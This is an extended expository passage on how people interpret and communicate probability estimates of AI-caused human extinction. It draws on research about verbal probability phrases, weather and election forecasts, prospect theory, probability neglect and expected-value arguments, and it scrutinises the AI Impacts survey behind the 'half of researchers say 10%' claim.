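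The statement did not specify how likely extinction is, when it might happen or how much a government should spend to prevent it. Readers can't infer the likelihood from the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, because the comparison is about priority. A risk can deserve the same priority as a much more likely one if it would do more harm.

Kent's board believed it had agreed on the odds, whereas the people who signed the 2023 statement could see that it gave none. The public, however, could easily mistake hundreds of signatures under one sentence for agreement about how likely extinction is. The statement was strong evidence that many informed people took the risk seriously, but not that they thought it was large.

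### Choosing between words and numbers

Most people prefer words when they convey uncertainty and numbers when they receive it, which researchers call the preference paradox. Speakers reasonably argue that a number can imply more knowledge than they have. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (1999) asked two cancer specialists to estimate hundreds of probabilities for a computer model, and the specialists said they thought more in words when they were less sure. A researcher who has only a vague sense of dread about AI may report it more faithfully as "a real danger" than as 15%.

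The same two doctors also show the problem with using words. Earlier tests had put "improbable" at about 15%, but they took it to mean 5% or less. Cancer doctors rarely tell a patient that something is impossible, so they use "improbable" for events that almost never happen. AI researchers may well have similar habits that outsiders don't know about.

Vague words can also protect speakers to the detriment of listeners. Dhami and Mandel report that when an improbable event happens, people who had called it "a small chance" lose less credibility than people who had called it "doubtful". A speaker can therefore choose a phrase that protects their credibility whatever happens. Kent thought his colleagues used "serious possibility" partly to avoid responsibility for an estimate.

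The case for numbers is strongest when probabilities are small, and much of the disagreement about AI concerns small probabilities. People use at most about ten phrases for likelihood, and they read phrases meant for chances under 10% as meaning much higher chances. Hinton called 1% silly and 10% "not unreasonable", yet both fit the IPCC's "very unlikely". Comparative phrases are no better. For *How much more probable is "much more probable"?*, Elsaesser and Henrion (1989) asked 19 technical staff at an American research company to choose phrases for changes in probability. The staff based their choices on the difference between the two probabilities, not the ratio. By the cutoffs fitted to their answers, a rise from 1% to 10% makes an event only "a little more likely", even though its probability is ten times higher.

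Numbers are also easier to combine than words. People average and multiply them more accurately, and an argument like Joseph Carlsmith's, which multiplies six probabilities, could hardly be made in words. Speakers sometimes avoid figures for fear of confusing people who are bad at maths, but according to Dhami and Mandel, those people also have more trouble than others with words, and precise numbers don't put them at a further disadvantage. Another common argument for numbers is that others can check them against what happens, but this carries little weight for predictions of extinction.

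The experiments on climate reports support giving a phrase and a number together rather than a phrase alone, but they don't show that adding a phrase improves on a number alone. Dhami and Mandel argue that adding one can make communication worse, because a vague phrase can make the number seem vague too. The European Medicines Agency recommends describing side effects with both a word and a frequency, such as "common" and "1 in X", but patients who got both gave higher estimates of the side effects of a cancer treatment than patients who got only a precise number. After a forecast fails, a speaker who said "unlikely, 20%" loses more credibility than one who said "20%, unlikely". Dhami and Mandel favour precise numbers for serious decisions, but accept that a range may be the best anyone can honestly offer when several uncertainties combine.

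For a warning about AI, this favours putting the number before a positive word, as in "a 10% chance". The event needs to be described with as much care. In the Illinois experiment, people took "likely" to mean a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a specific number of metres of sea-level rise. The sentences differed in other ways too, so the vagueness of the first may not be the whole reason, but Budescu and colleagues advise defining an event as exactly as possible before attaching a probability to it. A warning that follows this advice would say "a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036" rather than "a 10% chance of doom".

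## How people read the probability of a one-off event

"A 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036" specifies a cause, an outcome and a date, but not what the 10% is a share of. Most percentages people come across are shares of something countable, such as voters or patients. Humanity can go extinct only once, so this 10% is not a share of any such group, and listeners who want one have to invent it.

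Listeners can easily take a 10% chance of extinction from AI to mean 10% of the wrong thing. If they think it refers to people, they will conclude that AI is certain to kill about 800 million of us and leave the rest alive. If they think it refers to experts, they will conclude that one in ten is convinced AI will kill everyone, while the others may see no danger at all. If they think it refers to years, they will conclude that the disaster happens about once a decade. Extinction can't happen repeatedly, but a listener might turn this reading into a 10% risk every year, which compounds to a 65% chance within ten years.

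*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) describes a psychiatrist who used to warn patients that the antidepressant Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many became anxious. He later told patients instead that three to five out of every ten people taking it had such problems, which seemed to worry them less. When he finally asked patients how they had understood the percentage, he learned that many had expected something to go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

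### A 30% chance of rain in five cities

In autumn 2002, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked 750 people in public places in five cities which of three explanations best fit a forecast of "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow": that it will rain for 30% of the time, in 30% of the region, or on 30% of the days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the third, that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten.

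| City | People asked | Chances of rain in the mass media | Most popular explanation | Share who chose "days" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 103 | Since 1965 | Days | About two-thirds |
| Amsterdam | 117 | Since 1975 | Time | Between a fifth and a third |
| Berlin | 219 | Since the late 1980s | Time | Between a fifth and a third |
| Milan | 203 | Only on the internet | Time | Between a fifth and a third |
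| Athens | 108 | None | Time, with answers fairly evenly spread | Between a fifth and a third |

About a quarter of New Yorkers chose "time" and a few chose "region". Both groups assumed that it would rain and were unsure only for how long or where. Someone who made the same mistake about AI would think that a disaster was certain but would affect only some people, rather than that it might happen and would affect everyone.

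Amsterdam's residents had learned little from 27 years of hearing such forecasts, and understood them no better than Berliners did. The Dutch weather service may have added to the confusion, because its website explained a 10–30% chance as rain "almost nowhere", which describes how much of the region will get rain.

When asked to explain a 30% chance of rain in their own words, several people in New York and Berlin said it meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. People may be even more likely to make this mistake about AI, because pollsters do survey experts about extinction. A young woman in Athens came closer to the intended meaning: "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow."

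Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend stating the reference class every time. But in *How to improve people's interpretation of probabilities of precipitation*, Juanchich and Sirota (2016) tested this in two studies with 1,337 British and American people and found that it helped only when the forecast also specified the area.

The same two psychologists later suspected that researchers had made people look more confused than they were. For *Not as gloomy as we thought* (2018), they asked 92 Americans to rate the usual explanations of a 30% chance of rain, and about a third found "30% of the days like tomorrow" absolutely incomprehensible. They then gave 114 other Americans a new correct option, which said it will rain "according to 30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts", meaning a set of computer simulations. This time 59% chose correctly.

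That result may overstate public understanding. In a pilot test, 29% of people thought the new wording referred to forecasters, and the main question had no separate option for that interpretation. Some of the 59% may therefore have believed that 30% of meteorologists expected rain. A plainer question to the same 114 people gives better evidence. Of them, 73% recognised that it might not rain at all, while about a quarter thought rain was certain.

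A simple addition may help that remaining quarter. The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) describes three experiments by the psychologist Susan Joslyn and her colleagues with more than 450 students. Only about half understood that a chance of rain doesn't indicate how long or how widely it will rain. Students made fewer mistakes when the forecast also included the chance of no rain. Adding "and a 90% chance that it won't" to a warning about AI should likewise make it clearer that the 10% is not a death toll. But it would also direct attention towards survival, much as the word "unlikely" does.

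### Winning chances mistaken for vote shares

Elections are a closer analogy to extinction than rain is, because they are rare. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) point out in *Projecting Confidence* that people know what to do about a 35% chance of rain but have little experience with a candidate who has a 35% chance of winning.

Westwood and colleagues showed 4,151 members of an American survey panel a forecast for an invented Senate race. The forecast gave a candidate's expected share of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning, or both. The two numbers can be very different. In the polls they simulated, an expected 55% of the vote corresponded to an 87% chance of winning.

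People who read that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning expected a landslide, with about 65% of the vote on average. Those who read the equivalent vote share expected about 57%. Some people confused the two quantities. Among those who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% estimated a vote share within a point of that number, compared with 2.1% of those who saw both numbers. Stating the death toll separately from its probability might help readers of a warning about AI in the same way.

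Respondents also moved the chance of winning towards 50%. Those who read 87% put the candidate's chance at 70% on average. Readers of climate reports similarly took words for likelihood to mean chances closer to 50%. If people treat small chances of extinction in this way, they will take 10% to mean more than 10%. But people can understand a forecaster's number and still doubt it. Respondents had good reason to be sceptical, because many forecasters had given Hillary Clinton a better than 90% chance of winning in 2016.

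In a second experiment, 1,171 people played a voting game for money. Each started with $15 and could pay $1 per round to vote for their team. They gained $2 if their team won the round and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw their team's expected vote share and its chance of winning. They voted less often as the chance of winning moved away from 50%, by about 7 percentage points when one side had a 90% chance. The vote share had no detectable effect. The result was the same among players who remembered the numbers correctly, and skill with probabilities made no difference.

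Neither this study nor the rain studies tested figures for AI extinction. They give good reason to expect that some people will mistake a figure like Evan Hubinger's for a death toll or a count of experts, but they can't show how many.

### Evidence that people can use probabilities

Much of the research on weather forecasts is more encouraging. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2021) describes an experiment in which Zimbabwean farmers with little or no formal training in mathematics chose crops, then spun a wheel marked with the chances of a wet or a dry year. Their choices improved as they went on. In experiments at Joslyn's laboratory, Americans given numerical chances made better decisions than those given a single forecast, and trusted the forecast more. This was equally true of people who had not gone beyond high school and people with a college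 education.

Some psychologists, including Gigerenzer, recommend frequencies such as "1 time in 10" because they think people find them easier than percentages. But Raftery reports in *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) that Joslyn and a colleague found people understood weather forecasts better as percentages, such as "a 10% chance". *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (Mylne, 2023), a review for Britain's national weather service, the Met Office, finds the evidence divided.

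In another experiment Raftery describes, people had to decide whether to issue a warning of winds above 20 knots. They made few errors when they saw the chance that the wind would be above that speed, and far more when they saw the chance that it would be below. Which of the two chances they saw mattered much more than the format of the number. By the same logic, someone deciding whether to support limits on AI should hear the chance of catastrophe, and not only the chance of avoiding it.

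Mylne concludes that the public can understand probabilities and make better decisions with them, as long as forecasters present them well and define the event clearly. This is easier with rain than with extinction, because people have seen rain before and soon learn whether leaving an umbrella at home was a mistake. The Zimbabwean farmers improved by spinning the wheel repeatedly, but people can't get repeated practice with extinction. The weather research supports trusting people to understand a figure of 10%, provided that the speaker explains what it refers to.

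### Whether a one-off probability means anything

Listeners' confusion partly reflects a disagreement among experts. Richard von Mises thought probability had no meaning for a single case. Gigerenzer and colleagues object on more practical grounds that a single-event probability leaves listeners to guess the reference class. The forecasting researchers Murphy and Winkler, whom they quote, thought no reference class was needed. In their view, "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" is about tomorrow alone and means the forecaster would be equally happy with $3 for certain or $10 if it rains.

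This is Bruno de Finetti's betting definition of probability applied to the weather. It also gives "a 10% chance of extinction" a meaning, but only as a description of the speaker's belief. We can learn from Hubinger's figure how strongly he believes that AI will kill everyone within a decade, but not whether that degree of belief is justified.

We can test a rain forecaster's calibration by comparing many forecasts with what happened, as David Spiegelhalter describes. The reference class is then a set of forecasts. Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that meteorologists check their accuracy this way even if they define the probability by a bet.

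In GBH's *Pop quiz: 20 percent chance of rain. Do you need an umbrella?* (2014), the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg suggests a different reference class, days with similar weather. If it rained after 200 out of 1,000 such days, we might call that a 20% chance. He doesn't think this settles what the number means. One difficulty is deciding which days count as similar.

Checking calibration also requires many results. A daily weather forecaster gets 365 a year, but someone who forecast every American presidential election for a century would get only 25. The political scientists Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, quoted in the blog post *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), argue that there is too little data to tell whether election forecasters are any good.

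Extinction forecasts are far harder to check because, as with tournament scores, survival to the deadline would be only weak evidence for a low forecast over a high one. Pooling forecasts about nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids wouldn't solve the problem, because anyone alive to check them would find that humanity had survived every danger, however large the risks had been.

Frequentists are right that nobody can observe a 10% probability of AI catastrophe as a frequency. The number is still meaningful, because someone who believes it has reason to accept much more burdensome precautions than someone who believes the probability is 0.01%. Whether an estimate that nobody can check should guide public policy is a separate dispute.

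### Naming what the 10% counts

A speaker explaining "there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036" could name the reference class in at least three ways.

| Rewritten sentence | What the 10% counts | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| "Imagine a hundred ways the years to 2036 could go, all equally likely as far as I can tell. In ten of them AI kills everyone, and in ninety it doesn't." | Imagined futures | Where the ten came from. Listeners may think a computer simulated them, when the speaker only used judgement |
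| "I put this among the events I consider 10% likely, and I expect about one in ten of those to happen." | The speaker's forecasts | How accurate the earlier forecasts were, and whether that skill extends to extinction |
| "I think AI is as likely to kill everyone by 2036 as I am to draw the only black ball from a bag of ten." | Draws from a bag | How firm the figure is. Anyone can count the balls, but the speaker may change their mind about AI tomorrow |

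The version with a hundred futures is probably the best for a general audience. It makes clear that AI might kill nobody, and the woman in Athens thought of something very like it unprompted. It is also easy to draw. The Met Office's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts* uses a similar idea for rain, with ten weather symbols, three of which show rain.

In all three versions the speaker needs to keep the words "I" and "I think", or a listener may mistake one person's estimate for the view of experts in general. The speaker also needs to explain that a 10% chance of extinction doesn't imply a 90% chance that things go well. In the other ninety futures AI doesn't kill everyone, but in some of them it might kill billions of people or take permanent control of the survivors.

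## How people react to small chances of an enormous loss

People who understand exactly what "a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036" means can still misjudge how much it should matter. Psychologists have documented two opposite errors. Sometimes people act as though a small chance were several times larger than it is, which is called overweighting, and sometimes they treat it as zero.

The usual standard for judging these errors is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing $400, for example, has an expected loss of $4. Someone who couldn't easily cover the loss may sensibly pay a bit more than $4 to avoid it, which is why people buy insurance. Paying $40, or refusing to pay anything, is harder to justify.

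### Giving a small chance too much weight

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, tested 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford. On a computer, each student chose between a gamble, such as a 5% chance of losing $100, and each of a series of certain losses. From these choices, they worked out which certain loss the student considered as bad as the gamble. The median student considered a 5% chance of losing $100 as bad as losing $8, although the expected loss is $5, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as losing $14, more than three times the expected loss of $4.

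They then fitted a formula for the weight that a chance of loss receives in a decision:

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

Here p is the stated probability and w(p) is its weight. The weight describes choices rather than beliefs, so someone can know that a chance is 1% and still choose as if it were 4%. For a 1% chance, 0.01^0.69 is about 0.042 and 0.99^0.69 is about 0.993. Their sum is 1.035, and raising that to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.051. Dividing 0.042 by 1.051 gives a weight of about 0.04, or 4%. For a 10% chance, the same steps give 0.204 divided by 1.200, or 17%.

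| Stated chance of a loss | Weight in the decision | Weight divided by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 11% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 17% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 77% | 0.9 |

If people treated extinction this way, they would give a small chance of it more weight than expected value warrants, but they would underrate changes in that chance. A rise from 1% to 10% would make extinction ten times as likely but only about quadruple the weight people gave it. A policy that halved the risk from 10% to 5% would reduce that weight by only about a third.

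It is far from certain that the formula applies to extinction. The students considered only hypothetical losses of up to $400, and each received $25 whatever they chose. Tversky and Kahneman expected people to be cautious about small chances of loss only "provided the outcomes are not extreme". They also found that the formula fitted well only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, so the 4% weight for a 1% chance is an extrapolation.

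Tversky and Kahneman cite some evidence from larger stakes. In an experiment in Beijing, students could earn about three times their normal monthly income, and they still valued a 5% chance of winning at about three times its expected value. But those students stood to gain money, and no experimenter could ethically threaten people with losses that large. Participants in both experiments also knew the exact odds. Tversky and Kahneman thought people would weigh chances differently when the odds were unknown, as they are for AI catastrophe.

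### Treating a small chance as zero

The formula is least reliable close to zero, where Tversky and Kahneman warned that people may either greatly overweight a chance or ignore it completely. *Probability Neglect*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), describes insurance experiments in which people did both. They would pay little or nothing to insure against a risk below a certain threshold, but far more than the expected loss once the risk was above it. In another study, people read that their chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, and 90% said they wouldn't wear a seat belt, although that chance adds up to 1% over 40,000 trips.

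Ignoring a tiny risk can be reasonable for one person but not for a government. Sunstein's example is a risk of one in 500,000, which hardly deserves an individual's attention but would kill about 400 people in a population of 200 million. A risk of extinction is different because the deaths would all come together or not at all, so a government wouldn't have a steady number of deaths each year to remind it of the danger.

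People also have trouble telling small chances apart. In a study that Sunstein cites, people offered about the same amount for insurance whether the risk was one in 650, one in 6,300 or one in 68,000. Each person saw only one risk and so had nothing to compare it with, but comparison doesn't solve the problem. In another study, people would pay only 20% more to reduce a risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although the benefit was three times as large.

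These findings matter more for low estimates of AI risk than for high ones. Yann LeCun's upper limit of 0.01%, or one in 10,000, is within the range where people in the insurance study barely responded to differences in the odds. If he had said 0.001%, listeners might well have reacted the same way. Estimates around 10% are much larger than the risks in that study, so it gives little reason to expect people to round them to zero.

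People are also especially keen to eliminate a risk. They care much more about reducing a risk from 1% to zero than from 4% to 3%, although both changes prevent the same expected harm. This puts supporters of AI regulation at a disadvantage, because they can honestly promise to make a catastrophe less likely but not impossible.

In *The Improbability Scale*, the physicist David Ritchie (2005) proposed a different way to state small chances, which is to count the zeros, so that a chance of one in ten scores 1, one in a hundred scores 2 and one in 10,000 scores 4. The scale would make it easier to see the difference between 0.01% and 0.001%. But it would make the difference between 1% and 10% look trivial, and a more likely danger would get a lower score. Ritchie reports no test of whether readers understand the scale.

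### Reading the odds or learning from experience

The students in Tversky and Kahneman's study read the odds on a screen. In daily life, people more often learn about risks by taking them and seeing what happens, which can make them err in the opposite direction.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel a set of choices between gambles. Half read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each as often as they liked to see its outcomes before choosing one for real. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by clicking.

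Most people who clicked didn't do it often enough to learn the odds. The median was 15 clicks, about seven for each button, and an event with a 10% chance has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven tries. Across all six choices, 78% of the students saw the rare event less often than its odds implied. Psychologists disagree about whether these small samples are the whole explanation. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people also give too little weight to the rare events they have seen.

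The dispute hardly matters for extinction, because nobody has seen it happen. People can learn the odds only from a description, while every uneventful year and harmless conversation with a chatbot gives them experience of safety. Someone who reads a 10% estimate may therefore take it very seriously at first and gradually stop worrying, even if nothing has made the estimate less credible.

That extrapolates from very small stakes. Each point was worth two cents, and Hertwig and colleagues counted any outcome with a chance of up to 20% as rare. Experience also doesn't always reassure people. The senior staff whom Samuel Marks described as the most worried presumably have more experience with AI than almost anyone.

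### When fear crowds out the odds

"Probability neglect" is Sunstein's term for the tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is. He thinks strong emotions make this much worse. His main evidence comes from Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001).

In one experiment, people imagined facing either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and said what they would pay to avoid it. The median person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of the penalty and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. The size of the chance mattered far less to people who imagined the shock.

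Another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments did not replicate. They asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When people had a 1% chance of getting their choice, 70% preferred the kiss, but when they were certain to get it, only 35% did. This suggested that emotion makes people overvalue a small chance. When Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2*, the figures were 47% and 51%, a small difference in the opposite direction. The experiment with electric shocks is more relevant to a catastrophe, but FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated studies, lists no attempt to repeat it.

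Separate evidence suggests that a vivid description makes people respond more strongly to the same small risk. Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser asked law students at Harvard and Chicago what they would pay to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of cancer. According to Reason's *Fear Factor* (2011), students who had read an emotional account of the disease said they would pay four times as much. The payments were hypothetical, but cancer resembles extinction more closely than losing $20 does.

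If Sunstein is right, "AI could kill all humans" probably affects people more than the number that follows it, and a listener might be almost as alarmed by 1% as by 10%. He advises governments that want to raise concern about a genuine danger to describe the worst case instead of giving statistics. Large differences in probability still affect people, he thinks, though less than they should, and people pay more attention to the odds when they can see what they would give up by taking a precaution. So people would probably think harder about whether the risk is 1% or 10% if they were considering a proposal to delay AI that might otherwise cure diseases.

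Extinction also may not frighten people the way a shock does. Most people can easily imagine a shock, but they may find the death of eight billion people too abstract to feel much about.

### How bad people think extinction would be

How much a small chance of extinction should matter also depends on how bad extinction would be. To study how people judge this, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to consider three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second or between the second and third.

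Someone who counts only deaths will say that going from nobody dying to 80% of people dying is worse than going from 80% to 100%. People who care more about humanity's future will say the reverse, because survivors can recover from a catastrophe. Parfit also thought the final 20% made the bigger difference, but he correctly expected most people to disagree. The table shows the share of people who agreed with him.

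| Group | Plain question | With a reminder about the long-term future | If humanity's future would be wonderful |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| American public | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | Not tested | 77% |
| People whose main cause is reducing existential risk | 86% | Not tested | 95% |

Most people seem to focus on the immediate victims. When Schubert and colleagues replaced humans with zebras, 44% of the British group and 35% of the American group thought losing the final 20% made the bigger difference. Reminding people to think about the long-term consequences had a similar effect, which suggests many hadn't considered them. But the reminder was explicit, and some may have taken it as a hint about the right answer.

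In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78% said extinction would be bad, and people felt strongly that humanity should prevent it. But the public doesn't usually see it as far worse than a disaster that kills most people. AI researchers who believe that extinction would destroy a future worth more than all the lives now at stake can't assume that their listeners agree. Most of the people in the last row of the table do hold this belief, although only 28 of them answered the plain question.

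### The argument that a small chance is enough

Many people who worry about AI argue that society should act even if the chance of extinction is small. The argument has four premises:

1. Extinction would be an enormous loss.
2. There is some real chance that it will happen.
3. People can make it less likely.
4. When deciding what to do, people should multiply the size of each possible benefit by its probability.

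If all four are true, even a small reduction in the risk may be worth a great deal. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematicians working on AI safety. He writes that if they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

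The calculation multiplies a world population of more than eight billion by a fall in probability of 0.1 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.9%, which gives more than eight million lives. If the mathematicians instead reduced a 10% risk by a thousandth of its size, to 9.99%, the result would be about 800,000. Both figures are averages over possible futures, not forecasts of how many people would be saved. In the first case, the mathematicians' work would save everyone in one of a thousand equally likely futures and make no difference to extinction in the other 999.

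This version of the argument counts only people alive today, so it doesn't depend on Parfit's view. It also supports only the conclusion that the work is worth doing. To show that AI should be society's highest priority, someone would have to show that no other use of the same money and talent would do more good.

A thought experiment called Pascal's mugging challenges the fourth premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky devised it, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later retold it with the mathematician Blaise Pascal as the victim. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises you a fantastic reward tomorrow. Suppose the wallet contains $100 and you think there is one chance in a quadrillion that he will keep his word. If he promises anything worth more than $100 quadrillion, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. He can always raise his offer, so a person who strictly maximises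 expected value would hand over the wallet to anyone who promised enough.

The objection is weak if only people alive today count. One chance in a quadrillion of saving eight billion people is worth less than a hundred-thousandth of a life. But Bostrom has also estimated, conservatively in his view, that the future could contain at least 10 quadrillion human lives. By that count, one chance in a quadrillion of preventing extinction is worth ten lives, and someone who follows the rule should prefer it to saving nine people for certain. Many people would take this as a reason to reject the rule, at least for extremely small probabilities.

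Gowers's calculation can't show that AI deserves the effort more than other small risks do. Reducing the risk of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 0.1 percentage points would also be worth eight million lives. Precautions can create new dangers too. Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue that the United States overreacted to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident by building no new reactors for 30 years. According to Reason's *Fear Itself* (2011), they thought the coal plants built instead had probably harmed people's health far more.

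In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argue that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology, not from the technology itself. If they are right, a safety measure that left AI in the hands of a few companies might make extinction less likely but increase a more serious danger.

Critics can also question the numbers. Gowers considers what follows if mathematicians can reduce the risk by 0.1%, but nobody knows whether they can. Work on AI safety might raise the risk, for example by making companies confident enough to build more dangerous systems. An increase of 0.1 percentage points would cause as many expected deaths as the same reduction would prevent.

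The size of the risk is just as uncertain. *AI Might Kill Everyone*, a post by a writer named Matthew on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance of doom at a few per cent. A commenter replied that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and guessed that humanity's chance of extinction in the next ten years was about one in 10 million. If the commenter is right, removing the whole risk for a decade would save only about 800 lives in expectation. At 3%, it would save more than 240 million. The value of removing the risk therefore depends heavily on the estimate, though other mammals are a poor reference class because none of them has built AI.

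People who worry about AI often reply that the chances aren't small. Matthew knows a philosopher who puts the chance at 30%. Gowers notes that in some circles a 30% chance of extinction within five years is "not an extreme position", although he is too uncertain to endorse any figure. PauseAI's campaign page *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* quotes Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, saying he has met nobody in an AI lab who puts the risk from training a next-generation model below 1%.

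Arguing that the risk is as high as 10% is a good answer to Pascal's mugging, because nobody needs an exotic theory to justify precautions against a 10% chance of death. It is a weaker answer to people who doubt the 10% estimate. It also doesn't show how much any particular action would help. Even if the risk is 10%, one person's donation might reduce it by one part in a billion, and the case for donating would then rest on a tiny probability again.

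### Whether the argument persuades people

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, tested how the public responds to this kind of reasoning. Most people already accept much of it. About two-thirds of the Americans they surveyed thought extinction within a century would be bad, and 92% of one group thought humanity could make it at least slightly less likely.

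People don't put extinction first when they compare it with other issues. When Coleman and colleagues asked only about extinction, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When another group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American thought there was a 5% chance of extinction this century, but that it would have to reach 30% to deserve top priority. In China the threshold was 40%.

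A threshold of 30% is hard to reconcile with expected value, given how many people would die. Coleman and colleagues tried to lower it by making the scale of the loss more obvious. In a survey of 1,000 Americans, they asked half the participants an extra question before the one about extinction: how likely would the death of everyone in a city of a million people have to be to deserve top priority? This reduced the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But it made no reliable difference when people chose between spending on extinction risks and on issues such as healthcare and education.

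The researchers then tried teaching expected value directly. In an experiment with 568 Americans, one group spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. One example was a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands, so preparing for it was worth the cost. Most learned the method, with 85% getting at least two of three practice questions right. The researchers then told the group to use it when answering questions about extinction.

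The training was meant to show why small chances matter, but it left participants' priorities almost unchanged. On a scale from −3 (strongly favouring other issues) to +3 (strongly favouring extinction risks), the trained group averaged −0.69 and the untrained group −0.68. The threshold for top priority didn't change reliably either. The training did lower people's estimates of the chance of extinction, with a median of 5% in the trained group and 12% in the untrained group.

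Coleman and colleagues can't say why the lesson failed. People may not have known how to apply it to extinction, or they may already have been reasoning in roughly this way. Their priorities may also rest on other beliefs, such as that people who are suffering now should be helped first. Some may accept that the risk can be reduced but doubt that anyone knows how.

The arithmetic in an argument like Gowers's is therefore unlikely to change many people's priorities on its own. This conclusion is tentative because participants in the experiments supplied their own probabilities and answered questions about extinction from any cause, including nuclear war and asteroids. Coleman and colleagues call for tests that name a single cause. A better test for warnings about AI would tell some people that the chance of extinction is 1% and others that it is 10%, then compare how much each group would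 give up to reduce it.

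## Comparing extinction odds with aeroplanes and other familiar risks

Multiplying eight billion lives by a small probability does not change most people's priorities. A speaker can instead compare the risk with one that people already have strong feelings about. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin made the best-known comparison of this kind in a 2023 New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*. They asked readers whether they would board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it said there was a 10% chance it would crash and kill everyone on board.

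They then wrote that in a 2022 survey of "over 700 top academics and researchers" behind the leading AI companies, half had put the chance of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 10% or more. They concluded that technology companies were racing "to put all of humanity on that plane".

The comparison works only if the survey figure is right and the researchers' estimates resemble engineers' estimates of a crash. It also depends on whether the passengers can choose whether to fly, what they would gain from the journey, and whether they would be safe on the ground.

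### Where "half of AI researchers" comes from

The figure comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a research group. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, both large machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. Most of the 738 weren't asked the question behind the 10%, because each person got a random selection of questions. Three of the survey's questions concerned extinction.

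| What AI Impacts asked for | People who answered | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that human inability to control future advanced AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 162 | 10% |
| The chance that future AI advances cause the same outcome | 149 | 5% |
| The chance that the long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming that machines can one day do every task better and more cheaply than people | 559 | 5% |

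*No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (Sundin, 2023) counts 81 people who answered 10% or more to the first question. They are half of the 162 who answered it, but less than 2% of the people AI Impacts contacted. Sundin calls the 162 a response rate of 4%, which is unfair because most of the others didn't refuse to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that random assignment makes the group for each question smaller but no less representative of everyone who took part. With 162 people, the margin of error on "half" is about eight percentage points.

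A bigger worry is that 83% of the people contacted didn't reply. AI Impacts answers that its invitations didn't mention risk. In its larger 2023 survey, people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, but that median was 5%, so that result doesn't help defend the 10% figure.

The 10% is also hard to reconcile with the answers to the second question. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe caused that way can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe from any cause, yet its median was twice as high. AI Impacts suggested that this might be chance, since different people answered each question, or that respondents found the more specific story more plausible. Chance now looks less likely to fully explain the gap, because *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the same two medians from much larger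 groups in 2023.

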